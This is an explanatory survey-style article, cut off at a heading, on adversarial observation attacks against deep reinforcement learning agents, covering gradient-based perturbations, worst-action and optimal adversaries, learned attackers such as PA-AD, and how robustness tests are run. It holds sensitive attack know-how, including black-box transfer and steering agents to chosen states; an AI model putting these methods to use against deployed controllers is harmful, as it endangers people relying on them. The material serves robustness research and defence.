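# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents: goals, budgets and timing

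## Attacks on image classifiers and how a reinforcement learning agent differs

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine learning system that makes the system go wrong. In deep reinforcement learning, a system called an agent uses a neural network to choose one action after another, such as moving a paddle in a video game or steering a vehicle, and learns by trial and error. An attacker usually attacks an agent by changing its observations. In a video game, a slight change to the pixels the agent receives can be enough to make it move the paddle down when it should have moved up.

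Most of the vocabulary for attacks on reinforcement learning agents comes from earlier work on image classifiers, networks that receive one picture and return one label. That vocabulary had largely settled by 2016. Some terms keep their meaning when applied to agents and others change, which readers of attack papers can easily miss because the words are the same.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for tiny changes that would make a network misclassify pictures it had classified correctly, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set of illustrations, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, though a viewer could hardly tell it from the original. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, the network was still right 51% of the time with noise strong enough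 to make the digits barely readable, while adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that standard deviation reduced its accuracy to zero.

The attacker's problem has a simple statement. Given a picture x with n pixel values, a classifier f and a wanted label l, find the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Finding the exact minimum is hard for a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues settled for an approximation: they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the wanted label, and searched over the weight until the label changed.

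An attack of this kind is targeted, because the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard the untargeted attack as weaker, since an attacker can always run a targeted attack for each wrong label and keep the result closest to the original input. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, distinguish four goals: lowering the classifier's confidence, causing any error, building an input from scratch that receives a chosen label, and altering a particular picture so that it receives a chosen label. Each of these goals concerns a single output for a single input.

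One can also turn the problem round: fix a limit ε on the size of the perturbation and do as much damage as possible within it. This is the form behind the phrase "perturbation budget". Either way the attacker needs a measure of size, and the usual ones are norms:

- L0 counts the pixel values that changed.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two pictures.
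- L∞, also called the max norm, is the largest change to any one value.

Carlini and Wagner warn that none of these matches human perception perfectly. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, add that L2 distance accumulates over pixels, so the same bound means different things at different resolutions. They give this as a reason researchers working on images often prefer L∞.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave another argument for the max norm. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, about 0.004, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that size. But a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the data. They used 0.007 on photographs and 0.25 on handwritten digits, which are almost pure black and white and stay legible under much larger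 changes.

### How attackers craft the perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which was used in the first attacks on agents. In a linear model with output w·x and one weight per pixel, adding a perturbation η shifts the output by w·η. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the largest shift comes from moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and an average weight magnitude m, the output then moves by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196 times the average weight magnitude.

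A neural network is not linear, but near a given picture one can approximate its loss by a linear function, with the gradient in the place of w. That gives

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and J for the loss that training minimised. A single backward pass through the network yields the gradient, so the attack is cheap. As written it is untargeted, since it only raises the loss on the correct label; to aim at a chosen label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the sign of the gradient. Against one network trained on handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues caused errors on 89.4% of the altered images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

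The formula above applies to the max norm. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives versions for the L2 and L1 norms, with g for the gradient. Under an L2 limit, the perturbation is ε√n · g/‖g‖₂, which is proportional to the gradient and so changes some pixels more than others. Under an L1 limit, the total change can be at most εn, and the attacker uses it all on the pixels with the largest gradient, changing each as much as possible.

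Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear models. Carlini and Wagner accepted this explanation in 2016, but later evidence is against it. A common type of network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and the explanation requires an image and its FGSM counterpart to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different regions, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Li and colleagues also object to the explanation, because attacks that alter very few pixels succeed too. Whatever the right explanation is, FGSM remains useful as a test that takes little compute.

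The fast gradient sign method was built for speed and does not try to find the smallest perturbation, a weakness that Carlini and Wagner stress. Their own method runs an optimiser for many steps to minimise the perturbation's size plus a penalty that falls as the target label's score overtakes the others. The Jacobian-based saliency map method (Papernot and colleagues, 2015) computes how strongly each input value affects each output and alters only the most influential values. On handwritten digits, it produced a chosen wrong label 97.1% of the time while changing an average of 4.02% of the input values.

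A network that withstands FGSM may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack, and so may an agent. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image tested.

### What the attacker knows, and when the attacker acts

Computing the gradient requires the network's architecture and weights. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has them and black-box otherwise. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues also described three intermediate cases: an attacker who has a training set similar to the original, one who can submit inputs and read the outputs, and one who can only collect recorded pairs of inputs and outputs.

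Black-box attacks often work because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen that an image made to fool one network frequently fooled another with a different architecture or different training data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) queried the victim for labels, trained a substitute model on them, and sent the victim adversarial examples made for the substitute. With 800 queries they caused error rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. The success of such an attack depends on both the model the examples were made for and the model attacked. On handwritten digits, a decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model they were made for, while a neural network misclassified between 1% and 38%.

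Attacks also differ in whether they happen during or after training. An evasion attack alters the input of a system after training. For example, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) got malicious PDF files past malware detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. A poisoning attack tampers with the data during training so that the system learns the wrong thing. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) still defines both in much the same way.

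### Reinforcement learning, through Pong

In Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down at the edge of the screen to keep the ball from getting past. The state is the full situation of the game at one time step, namely the positions and motion of the ball and paddles. The observation is what the agent receives, usually the last four screen images stacked together, because one image does not show which way the ball is moving. The founding papers often write s for both, which can confuse new readers. The usual attacker changes the observation but not the state.

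At each time step the agent picks an action. In the version that Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, used, the actions are up, down and stand still. The game answers with a new state and a reward: +1 when the agent wins, −1 when it loses and 0 while play goes on. One complete run of the task is an episode. The return is the total reward, and for the purposes of learning it usually discounts what comes later:

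Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

with γ a little below 1. Behzadan and Munir set it to 0.99, so that a point won 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won at once. Huang and colleagues, when they report what an attack did, use the plain undiscounted total, averaged over ten episodes.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A deterministic policy maps each observation to one action, while a stochastic policy maps it to a probability for each action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy.

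Most of the early attacks were on agents trained with one of two algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every available action and takes the action with the highest. During training it keeps its past experience, as records of state, action, reward and next state, in a replay memory, and it learns from random samples of that memory because successive moments of a game resemble each other too closely to be good training data. It also keeps a second, older copy of itself, the target network Q̂, which it refreshes at intervals. For each record the network moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

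r + γ · maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. Without the frozen copy the network would be chasing a target that moved with every update. The formula also shows an opening for an attacker: anyone who can alter s′ as the agent sees it can alter what the agent learns.

Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) learns a stochastic policy directly. Its actor outputs action probabilities, and its critic estimates V(s) to help judge how the actions turned out. Several learners run in parallel and update shared weights, which reduces the correlation between successive samples without a replay memory. The practical difference for an attacker is that A3C outputs probabilities while DQN outputs Q-values, which the attacker can turn into something like probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax maps any list of numbers to positive numbers that add up to one.

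### Where the classifier's terms stop fitting

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) wrote in *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, that work had mostly dealt with classification, although the security problems were just as relevant to reinforcement learning. Those problems carry over from classification to reinforcement learning less directly than this suggests.

FGSM raises the loss on the correct label y, but no one has labeled the correct action for each screen an agent sees. Huang and colleagues use the agent's own preferred action as y, which assumes that the agent already plays well. This is reasonable for a strong agent, but pushing a weak one off its preferred action may do no harm and could even help it. For DQN, they also pass the Q-values through a softmax, because the gradient of a hard choice of the best action is zero almost everywhere.

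A changed action also isn't necessarily a success for the attacker. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a rally in Pong. Perturbing the observation at step 84, when the ball was close to the agent's paddle, made the agent move down instead of up and miss. Perturbing it at step 25, when the ball was still far away, had no effect on the reward. A classifier test would count two fooled inputs equally. Because reward in many tasks is sparse and arrives late, the number of fooled observations can be a poor guide to the damage, and Lin and colleagues measure success by how much the attack reduces the agent's reward.

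An agent's observations also depend on one another, unlike a classifier's test images. An experimenter can attack test images in any order and average the results, because attacking one doesn't affect the others. In Pong, a wrong move changes the paddle's position, which affects every later observation. The agent may recover, or it may reach positions it rarely saw in training. An attacker can exploit this dependence by planning a series of perturbations that leads the agent step by step to a chosen state. Lin and colleagues call this an enchanting attack.

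An attacker targeting a reinforcement learning agent must also choose when to attack, a choice that doesn't arise with a single image. In an episode of L steps, the attacker can attack or not at each step, which gives 2^L possible schedules, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps. No one can try them all, and the effect of attacking at one step depends on what the attacker did at earlier steps, so any practical attack needs a rule of thumb for when to act.

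It is less obvious that adversarial examples will transfer between agents than between image classifiers, as Huang and colleagues point out, because an agent gathers its own training data. The algorithm and even the random starting weights affect which states it meets, so two agents trained on the same game could end up relying on different features of the screen. Evasion and poisoning are also harder to separate when an agent keeps learning while it acts, because one altered observation can both mislead its next action and enter its training data. In their 2016 survey, Papernot and colleagues warned of this danger for systems that train online.

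### The first papers, and what a test has to state

The papers that reworked the vocabulary for agents appeared within months of each other. In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir described an attack during training that tries to make the agent learn a policy the attacker chooses. Huang and colleagues followed in February with attacks on trained agents at every time step, and Lin and colleagues in March with attacks at selected moments. Jernej Kos and Dawn Song published another study in May, and more papers on agents came in 2018.

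Anyone testing an attack on an agent has to specify five things: the attacker's goal for the episode (such as a lower return, arrival at a particular state, or a particular learned policy), how much the attacker may change in one observation and over the whole episode, the steps at which the attacker acts, whether the agent is still learning, and the measure of success. A test of an attack on a classifier could leave out timing and use an error rate to measure success.

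## Attacks that lower the agent's reward

An attacker who wants an agent to fail usually tries to reduce the total reward it collects over an episode. Because the attacker perturbs one observation at a time, it needs a rule for choosing the perturbation at each time step. Some attacks push the agent away from its preferred action, and others push it towards the worst action available at that step. The most demanding attacks choose each perturbation by its effect on the whole episode, taking later perturbations into account. The three kinds of attack can give very different estimates of the same agent's robustness, and a tester who picks a weak attack may overestimate it.

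### Pushing the agent off its preferred action

Huang and colleagues treated every observation as an image to misclassify, with the agent's preferred action a* in the place of the correct label. Their loss is

J = −log π(a* | s)

This loss is close to zero when the agent is sure of a* and grows as the probability of a* falls. Attacks on image classifiers already used the model's own prediction as the label when the attacker didn't know the true one. The attacker computes a new perturbation at each time step with one step of FGSM on J. Lin and colleagues called this the uniform attack because the attacker perturbs every observation in the episode.

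For a DQN, π(a | s) is the softmax of the Q-values, since a hard choice of the best action would leave the loss without a usable gradient:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Now any change that narrows the gap between the best action and the others raises the loss, even before the agent's choice changes. The attack uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and during the game the agent still plays the action with the highest Q-value.

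Huang and colleagues trained agents to play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which learns a stochastic policy from complete episodes and limits how far each update may move it. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. Only one A3C agent qualified for Seaquest. Each agent's input was four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values between 0 and 1.

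A max-norm perturbation with ε = 0.001 often cut the average return by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the image is stored with 8 bits per pixel. For the same ε, the attack under an L1 limit did the most damage. At ε = 0.001, that limit allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 values from fully black to fully white. In one Pong example, the best L1 perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point. A person watching the screen might notice the fake ball, so the L1 attack suits cases where the attacker doesn't need to hide.

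All three training algorithms produced vulnerable agents, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable, especially under the max-norm attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The comparison used one fast attack rather than the strongest attack on each agent, so this ranking may partly reflect how well a single FGSM step works on each kind of network.

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers without access to the victim's weights. In one version, the attacker knew the training algorithm and architecture and computed the perturbations on another agent trained in the same way. In a harder version, the attacker did not know the algorithm either and used an agent trained with a different one. Both attackers had access to the game, which they needed to train their own agents. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games even perturbations from a different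 algorithm lowered the return considerably, especially at larger ε. Using a different algorithm barely weakened the L1 attack in most combinations. So adversarial examples can transfer, at least in these games, between agents that collected their own training data.

### From a wrong action to a harmful one

Pushing the agent off its preferred action doesn't determine which action it takes instead. Suppose a Pong agent gives probability 0.70 to moving up, 0.25 to standing still and 0.05 to moving down. A perturbation that changes these to 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 fully succeeds by the standard of the loss above, but if the paddle was already close enough to return the ball, standing still doesn't lower the agent's reward.

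Lin and colleagues use a targeted attack to make the agent's least-preferred action its first choice. That action is the one with the lowest Q-value for a DQN and the lowest probability for A3C. They find the perturbation with Carlini and Wagner's optimiser. They chose targets this way in their strategically-timed attack, which perturbs only selected steps, but the method works just as well at every step. As with classifiers, forcing one particular output can take a larger perturbation than forcing any change, so under a tight budget the targeted attack may fail where an untargeted one would have succeeded.

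Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, define an adversarial attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst possible action in its current state, meaning the one with the lowest Q-value. Classification has no equivalent of a worst action, since no wrong label is worse than the others. The definition assumes that the agent's Q-values are close to correct, which they argue is reasonable for a well-trained agent but cannot prove for neural networks.

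Their objective follows directly. If a_w is the worst action, the attacker minimises

J = −log π(a_w | s)

over the allowed changes to the observation. Because the logarithm always rises with its argument, minimising this J is the same as making a_w as probable as possible. The objective of Huang and colleagues makes a* as improbable as possible, and the probability that a* loses may go to any other action.

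Pattanaik and colleagues compute the gradient of J and try several step lengths along it. For each candidate observation, they find the action the agent would choose and that action's value in the true state, then keep the candidate that leads to the lowest value. A simpler version adds random noise several times instead of using the gradient, and selects a sample by the same check. Another version follows the gradient for the same number of steps and uses the final point without this check.

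They compared these attacks with the gradient sign method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The victims were double DQN agents, a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values. The gradient attack with the check lowered the reward most, followed by random noise with the check, and both did better than the gradient sign method and the gradient attack without the check. So checking the outcome against the Q-values seems to have mattered at least as much as the gradient did. The tasks also put the gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because its effect grows with the number of inputs and these agents observe only a handful of numbers. An agent that replaced the deep network with a simpler function, a sum of smooth bumps known as radial basis functions, resisted the attacks better.

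Three years later Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found an error in the version for continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies at a joint. The attacker looks for a false observation ŝ that makes the agent act badly. The agent acts on ŝ, but the world is still in state s, so the right measure of harm is Q(s, π(ŝ)). Pattanaik and colleagues instead took the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which treats the false observation as the true state. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack works better after the correction. The same mistake can weaken any attack of this kind.

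Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, considered an attacker who has the policy but neither its Q-values nor access to the environment. The attacker would like to minimise the average Q-value of the agent's actions,

Σₐ π(a | s + δ) · Q(s, a)

Wang argues that an optimal stochastic policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/μ), where μ is a positive constant for that state. The logarithm of the probability is then Q(s, a)/μ plus a constant, so the attacker can use log π(a | s) in place of the unknown Q-value. The perturbation that minimises Σₐ π(a | s + δ) · log π(a | s) also minimises the average Q-value. A trained agent satisfies this relation only roughly, and where it fails, a low probability is not reliable evidence that an action is bad. The same problem affects Lin and colleagues' rule for A3C.

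Wang compared three objectives: lowering the probability of the best action, raising that of the worst one, and the weighted sum. All of them used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and brings the result back within the budget after each. The victims were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method related to TRPO, to play Boxing, Space Invaders and Carnival. Each average covered 2,500 episodes. Against ordinary agents, all three objectives almost wiped out the return, with little difference between them. The choice of objective mattered only against agents trained under attack. In Boxing the gap was still small for two of these defended agents, but in Space Invaders the weighted sum left clearly lower returns than the other two objectives. Comparing attacks only on undefended agents can therefore hide differences that appear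 against defended ones.

### When the worst action serves the attacker badly

All the attacks described so far compute each perturbation as if it were the last. This can make an attack less effective, as an example with three states shows. An agent starts in state A and can take action x or y.

- Action x pays 1 and leads to state B. From there the agent collects 10 if nobody interferes and 0 if the attacker perturbs its observation.
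- Action y pays 0 and leads to state C, which is worth 5 whether or not the attacker does anything.

Without an attack, the agent chooses x and collects a total reward of 11. An attacker who follows the least-preferred-action rule sees that at A, x is worth 11 and y only 5, and forces y. The agent moves to C and ends the episode with 5. A more patient attacker lets the agent take x at A and collect 1, then attacks at B, so the agent ends with 1.

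| Action at A | Worth if no attack follows | Worth if the attacker also acts later |
|---|---|---|
| x | 11 | 1 |
| y | 5 | 5 |

The impatient attacker chooses wrongly because it relies on the middle column. Those Q-values come from ordinary training and assume no future attacks, but this attacker intends to attack again. Attacking at more steps doesn't help. An attacker who forces the worst action at every step still ends up at C, where there is nothing left to damage, and reduces the reward less than one who attacks once. The objective of Huang and colleagues leads to the same mistake, since with only two actions, pushing the agent off x means pushing it to y. So does Wang's weighted sum, which gives its best score to y.

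The two approaches agree whenever later attacks don't change the ranking of the actions. If the attacked value of B were 6 instead of 0, x would leave the agent with 7 and y would leave it with 5, so forcing y at once would be right. The approaches can disagree when a path that is good for an undisturbed agent passes through a place where the agent is easy to hurt. Driving fast along a cliff road is an example.

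A tester who used the least-preferred-action rule on this agent would report that it keeps 5 of its 11 points under attack, when it actually keeps 1.

### The optimal adversary

Defining the strongest possible attack requires a model that separates the true state from the observed one. Zhang and colleagues (2020) provided such a model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. Zhang and colleagues add a perturbation set B(s), which contains every false observation the attacker may present when the true state is s. In their experiments, B(s) contains all observations within ε of the true one under the max norm.

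The attacker is a function ν that picks one element of B(s) for each state s. The agent receives ν(s) and acts on it, but the environment transitions from the true state s. This differs from two other models that are also called robust reinforcement learning, one in which the physics changes, such as the friction of the floor, and one in which an opponent acts in the environment and pushes the agent.

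For a fixed agent, the value of each state under the strongest attacker satisfies a Bellman equation, an equation that expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · Ṽ(s′)]

The agent's action probabilities depend on the false observation ŝ, while the transition and the reward depend on the true state s. The last term, Ṽ(s′), is the value of the next state with the attacker still active, which the impatient attacker gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side, starting from any guess for Ṽ, converges to the true worst-case values.

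In the example, with γ = 1 and an attacker who can produce either action at A, the equation gives Ṽ(B) = 0 and Ṽ(C) = 5. The value at A is then the smaller of 1 + 0 and 0 + 5, which is 1.

The model assumes that the attacker follows a fixed, deterministic rule that depends only on the current state. That fits an attacker who may act at every step. An attacker limited to a few attacks must also consider how many remain, which the game state doesn't include.

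For any fixed agent, some attacker always lowers its reward the most. Finding the best agent against such an attacker is harder. Zhang and colleagues show a three-state case in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack, while an agent that acts at random is unaffected because it ignores its observations. They also prove that sometimes no single policy is best in every state. However, work that *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) builds on shows that a best robust policy does exist if B(s) contains only false observations that leave the best action unchanged. That policy is the same as the best ordinary one, though a trained network may not find it.

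Zhang and colleagues also show that the strongest attacker can reduce an agent's value by at most α times the largest shift in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. A small enough shift therefore guarantees a small loss, but the bound is loose. For γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two discounted returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound therefore rules out no possible loss unless the largest shift is less than about 1%.

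The bound inspired the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which became a standard baseline. It looks for the observation in B(s) that changes the agent's action distribution the most. Although a large loss requires a large change in the agent's actions, such a change need not cause a large loss. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to attacks that maximise deviation because the agent may take a different action and do about as well in the long run.

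The other attack from the 2020 paper, robust Sarsa, uses Q-values again, but the attacker learns them by watching the agent play. The attacker uses Sarsa, a method for learning the Q-values of the policy an agent is actually following, and adds a penalty that keeps these values from jumping when the action changes slightly, so that their gradient points in a useful direction. PPO agents require such an attack because PPO learns V(s), the value of a state, and no Q-values. Testers who wanted to use Pattanaik and colleagues' method on PPO therefore searched for the false observation with the lowest V(ŝ). Such an observation looks like a bad situation, but the agent's reaction to it may be sensible for the situation it is really in.

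### Learning the adversary

Solving the Bellman equation is easy for three states but impractical for an Atari game. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2021) instead trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, treating the fixed agent as part of the attacker's environment. At each step, a second neural network receives the true state and outputs a change to it. The attacker clips the result to B(s) and shows it to the agent. The agent acts and receives reward r, and the attacker's network receives −r. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can improve that network over many episodes, and Zhang and colleagues used PPO.

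They illustrate the idea with an agent that has to reach a target on a grid while avoiding traps. The agent stores its policy in a table rather than a neural network, and it always reaches the target without interference. An attacker who can shift its observed position by a single cell can repeatedly steer it into a trap. A smoother network would not fix this weakness, because the policy depends on its observations being accurate.

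The method needs no gradients from the agent, only the ability to run it many times in its environment and record the rewards. On simulated robots it was much stronger than earlier attacks. An agent controlling Ant, a four-legged robot, earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack, 4,934 under the critic attack, 268 under robust Sarsa and −872 under the learned attacker. The earlier attacks made the robot stop, while this one made it walk the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their attacker because a neural network trained for a limited time only approximates the attack that minimizes the agent's reward.

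This approach is hard to apply to images. On the Atari games of Huang and colleagues, the attacker's network would have to output 28,224 numbers at every step, which is nearly impossible to learn to do well by trial and error. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) builds on the fact that the attacker affects the game only through the agent's actions, of which an Atari game has at most 18. In its method, PA-AD, a learned "director" chooses the direction in which to push the agent's action probabilities. An "actor" then uses the gradients of the agent's network to find the perturbation within ε that pushes them furthest in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attacker always pushes as far as it can in its chosen direction, so in principle this division does not weaken the attack. Unlike the earlier learned attacker, PA-AD needs the agent's weights.

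They also give a useful test for attack methods. An attack has an optimal formulation if perfectly solving its objective yields a strongest attacker for every environment, agent and budget. They sort the earlier heuristics into four types and prove that each type can fail to produce a strongest attacker. The learned attacker of 2021 and PA-AD both pass the test. Passing doesn't guarantee that a finite training run will find a strongest attacker, because the test only evaluates the objective.

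Li and colleagues (2025) ran six attacks on the same PPO agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to hop or run. The numbers below are average returns, and ε is the most an attack can change any observed value (a max-norm limit).

| Body | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker (2021) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
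| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

The two attacks that account for the whole episode do more damage than the others almost everywhere, as the theory predicts. The learned attacker of 2021 did the most damage on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD did the most on Walker2d and Ant, although Sun and colleagues had reported that PA-AD beat all earlier methods in their own experiments. On Hopper, even robust Sarsa did slightly better than PA-AD. The learned attacker and PA-AD both have the right objective, so on each body at least one of them must have stopped well short of the optimum. The returns also vary widely. The return of 719 on Walker2d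 has a standard deviation of 1,079.

Work since then has mostly looked for better ways to use a given budget. Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested a simulated four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all its sensor readings, the robot wavered but still reached the goal. They call this a uniform attack, meaning uniform across sensor readings, not time steps. When they concentrated the same budget on the readings from its front, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal. Their own attack, STAR, learns which readings to perturb and tries to drive the agent into a wide range of vulnerable states. It outperformed existing methods in their experiments.

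Other recent papers change what the attacker must know or may do. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker has only recordings of the task being done safely, not necessarily by the agent under attack, and builds a substitute policy from them. This requires less access than the learned attacker of 2021, which avoids gradients but must run the victim through many episodes. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the newest defences, which use diffusion models, weaken norm-bounded attacks even at large ε. An optimal attacker is optimal only over its perturbation set, so an agent can withstand the strongest attack in B(s) and still fail against one outside it.

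### Which attack a robustness test needs

The return measured under any permitted attack is an upper limit on the agent's worst-case return, apart from noise from averaging over a limited number of episodes. One successful attack, however crude, is therefore enough to prove that an agent is vulnerable, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it is safe, because an untried attack might lower the return further.

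For an ordinary agent with no defence, an attack that pushes it off its preferred action is often a sufficient test. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, an untargeted attack with ten gradient steps and ε = 1/255 reduced one DQN's score in Pong from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, and another's in Freeway from 34 to 0. The same method is a poor way to rank training algorithms or show that a defence works, because a higher remaining score may only mean that the attack suited that network less well.

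Attacks that aim for the worst action are the better choice when a real attacker could not run the agent in its environment beforehand, or when mistakes lower the agent's reward immediately and later attacks would lower it by about the same amount whichever path the agent takes. These attacks need good Q-values or a policy whose probabilities rank actions sensibly. Without one of these, an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's robustness.

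Any claim about the worst case within a budget needs to be tested with a learned attacker, and preferably more than one. In the Walker2d row above, the agent kept 97% of its return under MAD but only 7% under PA-AD with the same ε. Training against a weak attack can also make an agent look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an Ant agent with critic-based perturbations, following Pattanaik and colleagues. They found that it earned 3,469 without attack and −672 under the strongest attack they tested, hardly better than the −872 of an agent with no defence.

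Testers can spot a weak attack by first comparing it with random noise of the same size, which is easy to run. In the 2020 paper, the critic attack left a Walker2d agent with a reward of 4,589, while random noise left it with 4,480. An attack that does no better than noise teaches the tester nothing about the agent. An attack can even raise the reward it is meant to lower. Li and colleagues' robustly trained Hopper agent earned 2,101 when left alone and 3,156 under the critic attack.

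A tester can also put more computation into the attack and see whether the return drops further. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari agents and found no further loss. In the 2021 paper, they ran hundreds of separately configured attackers against each agent and reported the lowest average return. They also trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness, since two agents trained the same way can differ a great deal.

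Researchers can guarantee that no perturbation in B(s) will change the agent's action by computing limits on the network's output over the whole set, rather than searching for a harmful perturbation. They then count the steps at which this guarantee holds. Zhang and colleagues did this for their Atari agents. One Pong agent, trained with the gradient-based form of their method, kept a perfect score of 21 under the ten-step attack, but none of its actions had this guarantee. The agent may well be robust, but the only evidence is that the attacks tried on it failed.

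The strongest attacker for testing an agent may not be the best one to train it against. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO training with training against the strongest perturbations. On HalfCheetah, training against these perturbations raised the worst return among their attacks from −213 to 1,079 but lowered the return without any attack from 5,048 to 1,412. They attribute the loss to the strong attacker, which creates many mediocre policies where gradient methods get stuck, and they recommend adjusting its strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that perturbations compound along an episode, so an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, while one that is too weak teaches the agent nothing useful.

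Attacks that need little computation are still used as baselines, to show how much a stronger method adds. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its new attack with random noise, with MAD and with two attacks based on the victims' critics. Testing a defence only against such baselines doesn't show how the agent copes with an attacker who plans ahead.

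## Attacks that steer the agent to a chosen state or objective

A targeted attack on a classifier succeeds when the network returns the label the attacker chose. The closest equivalent for an agent is to force it to take a chosen action at one step. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes such an attack on an agent that protects a computer network from malware. The attacker plants false reports about which machines are infected, choosing those that most increase the agent's Q-value for the chosen action.

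An attacker rarely cares about a single action. To get a delivery vehicle to a certain address, for example, the attacker needs a long series of turns, each correct for where the vehicle is at that point. The attacker therefore has to work out which actions lead to the outcome before trying to induce any of them. Lin and colleagues did this in 2017 by planning with a model of the game, and later researchers replaced the planning with learning.

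### The enchanting attack

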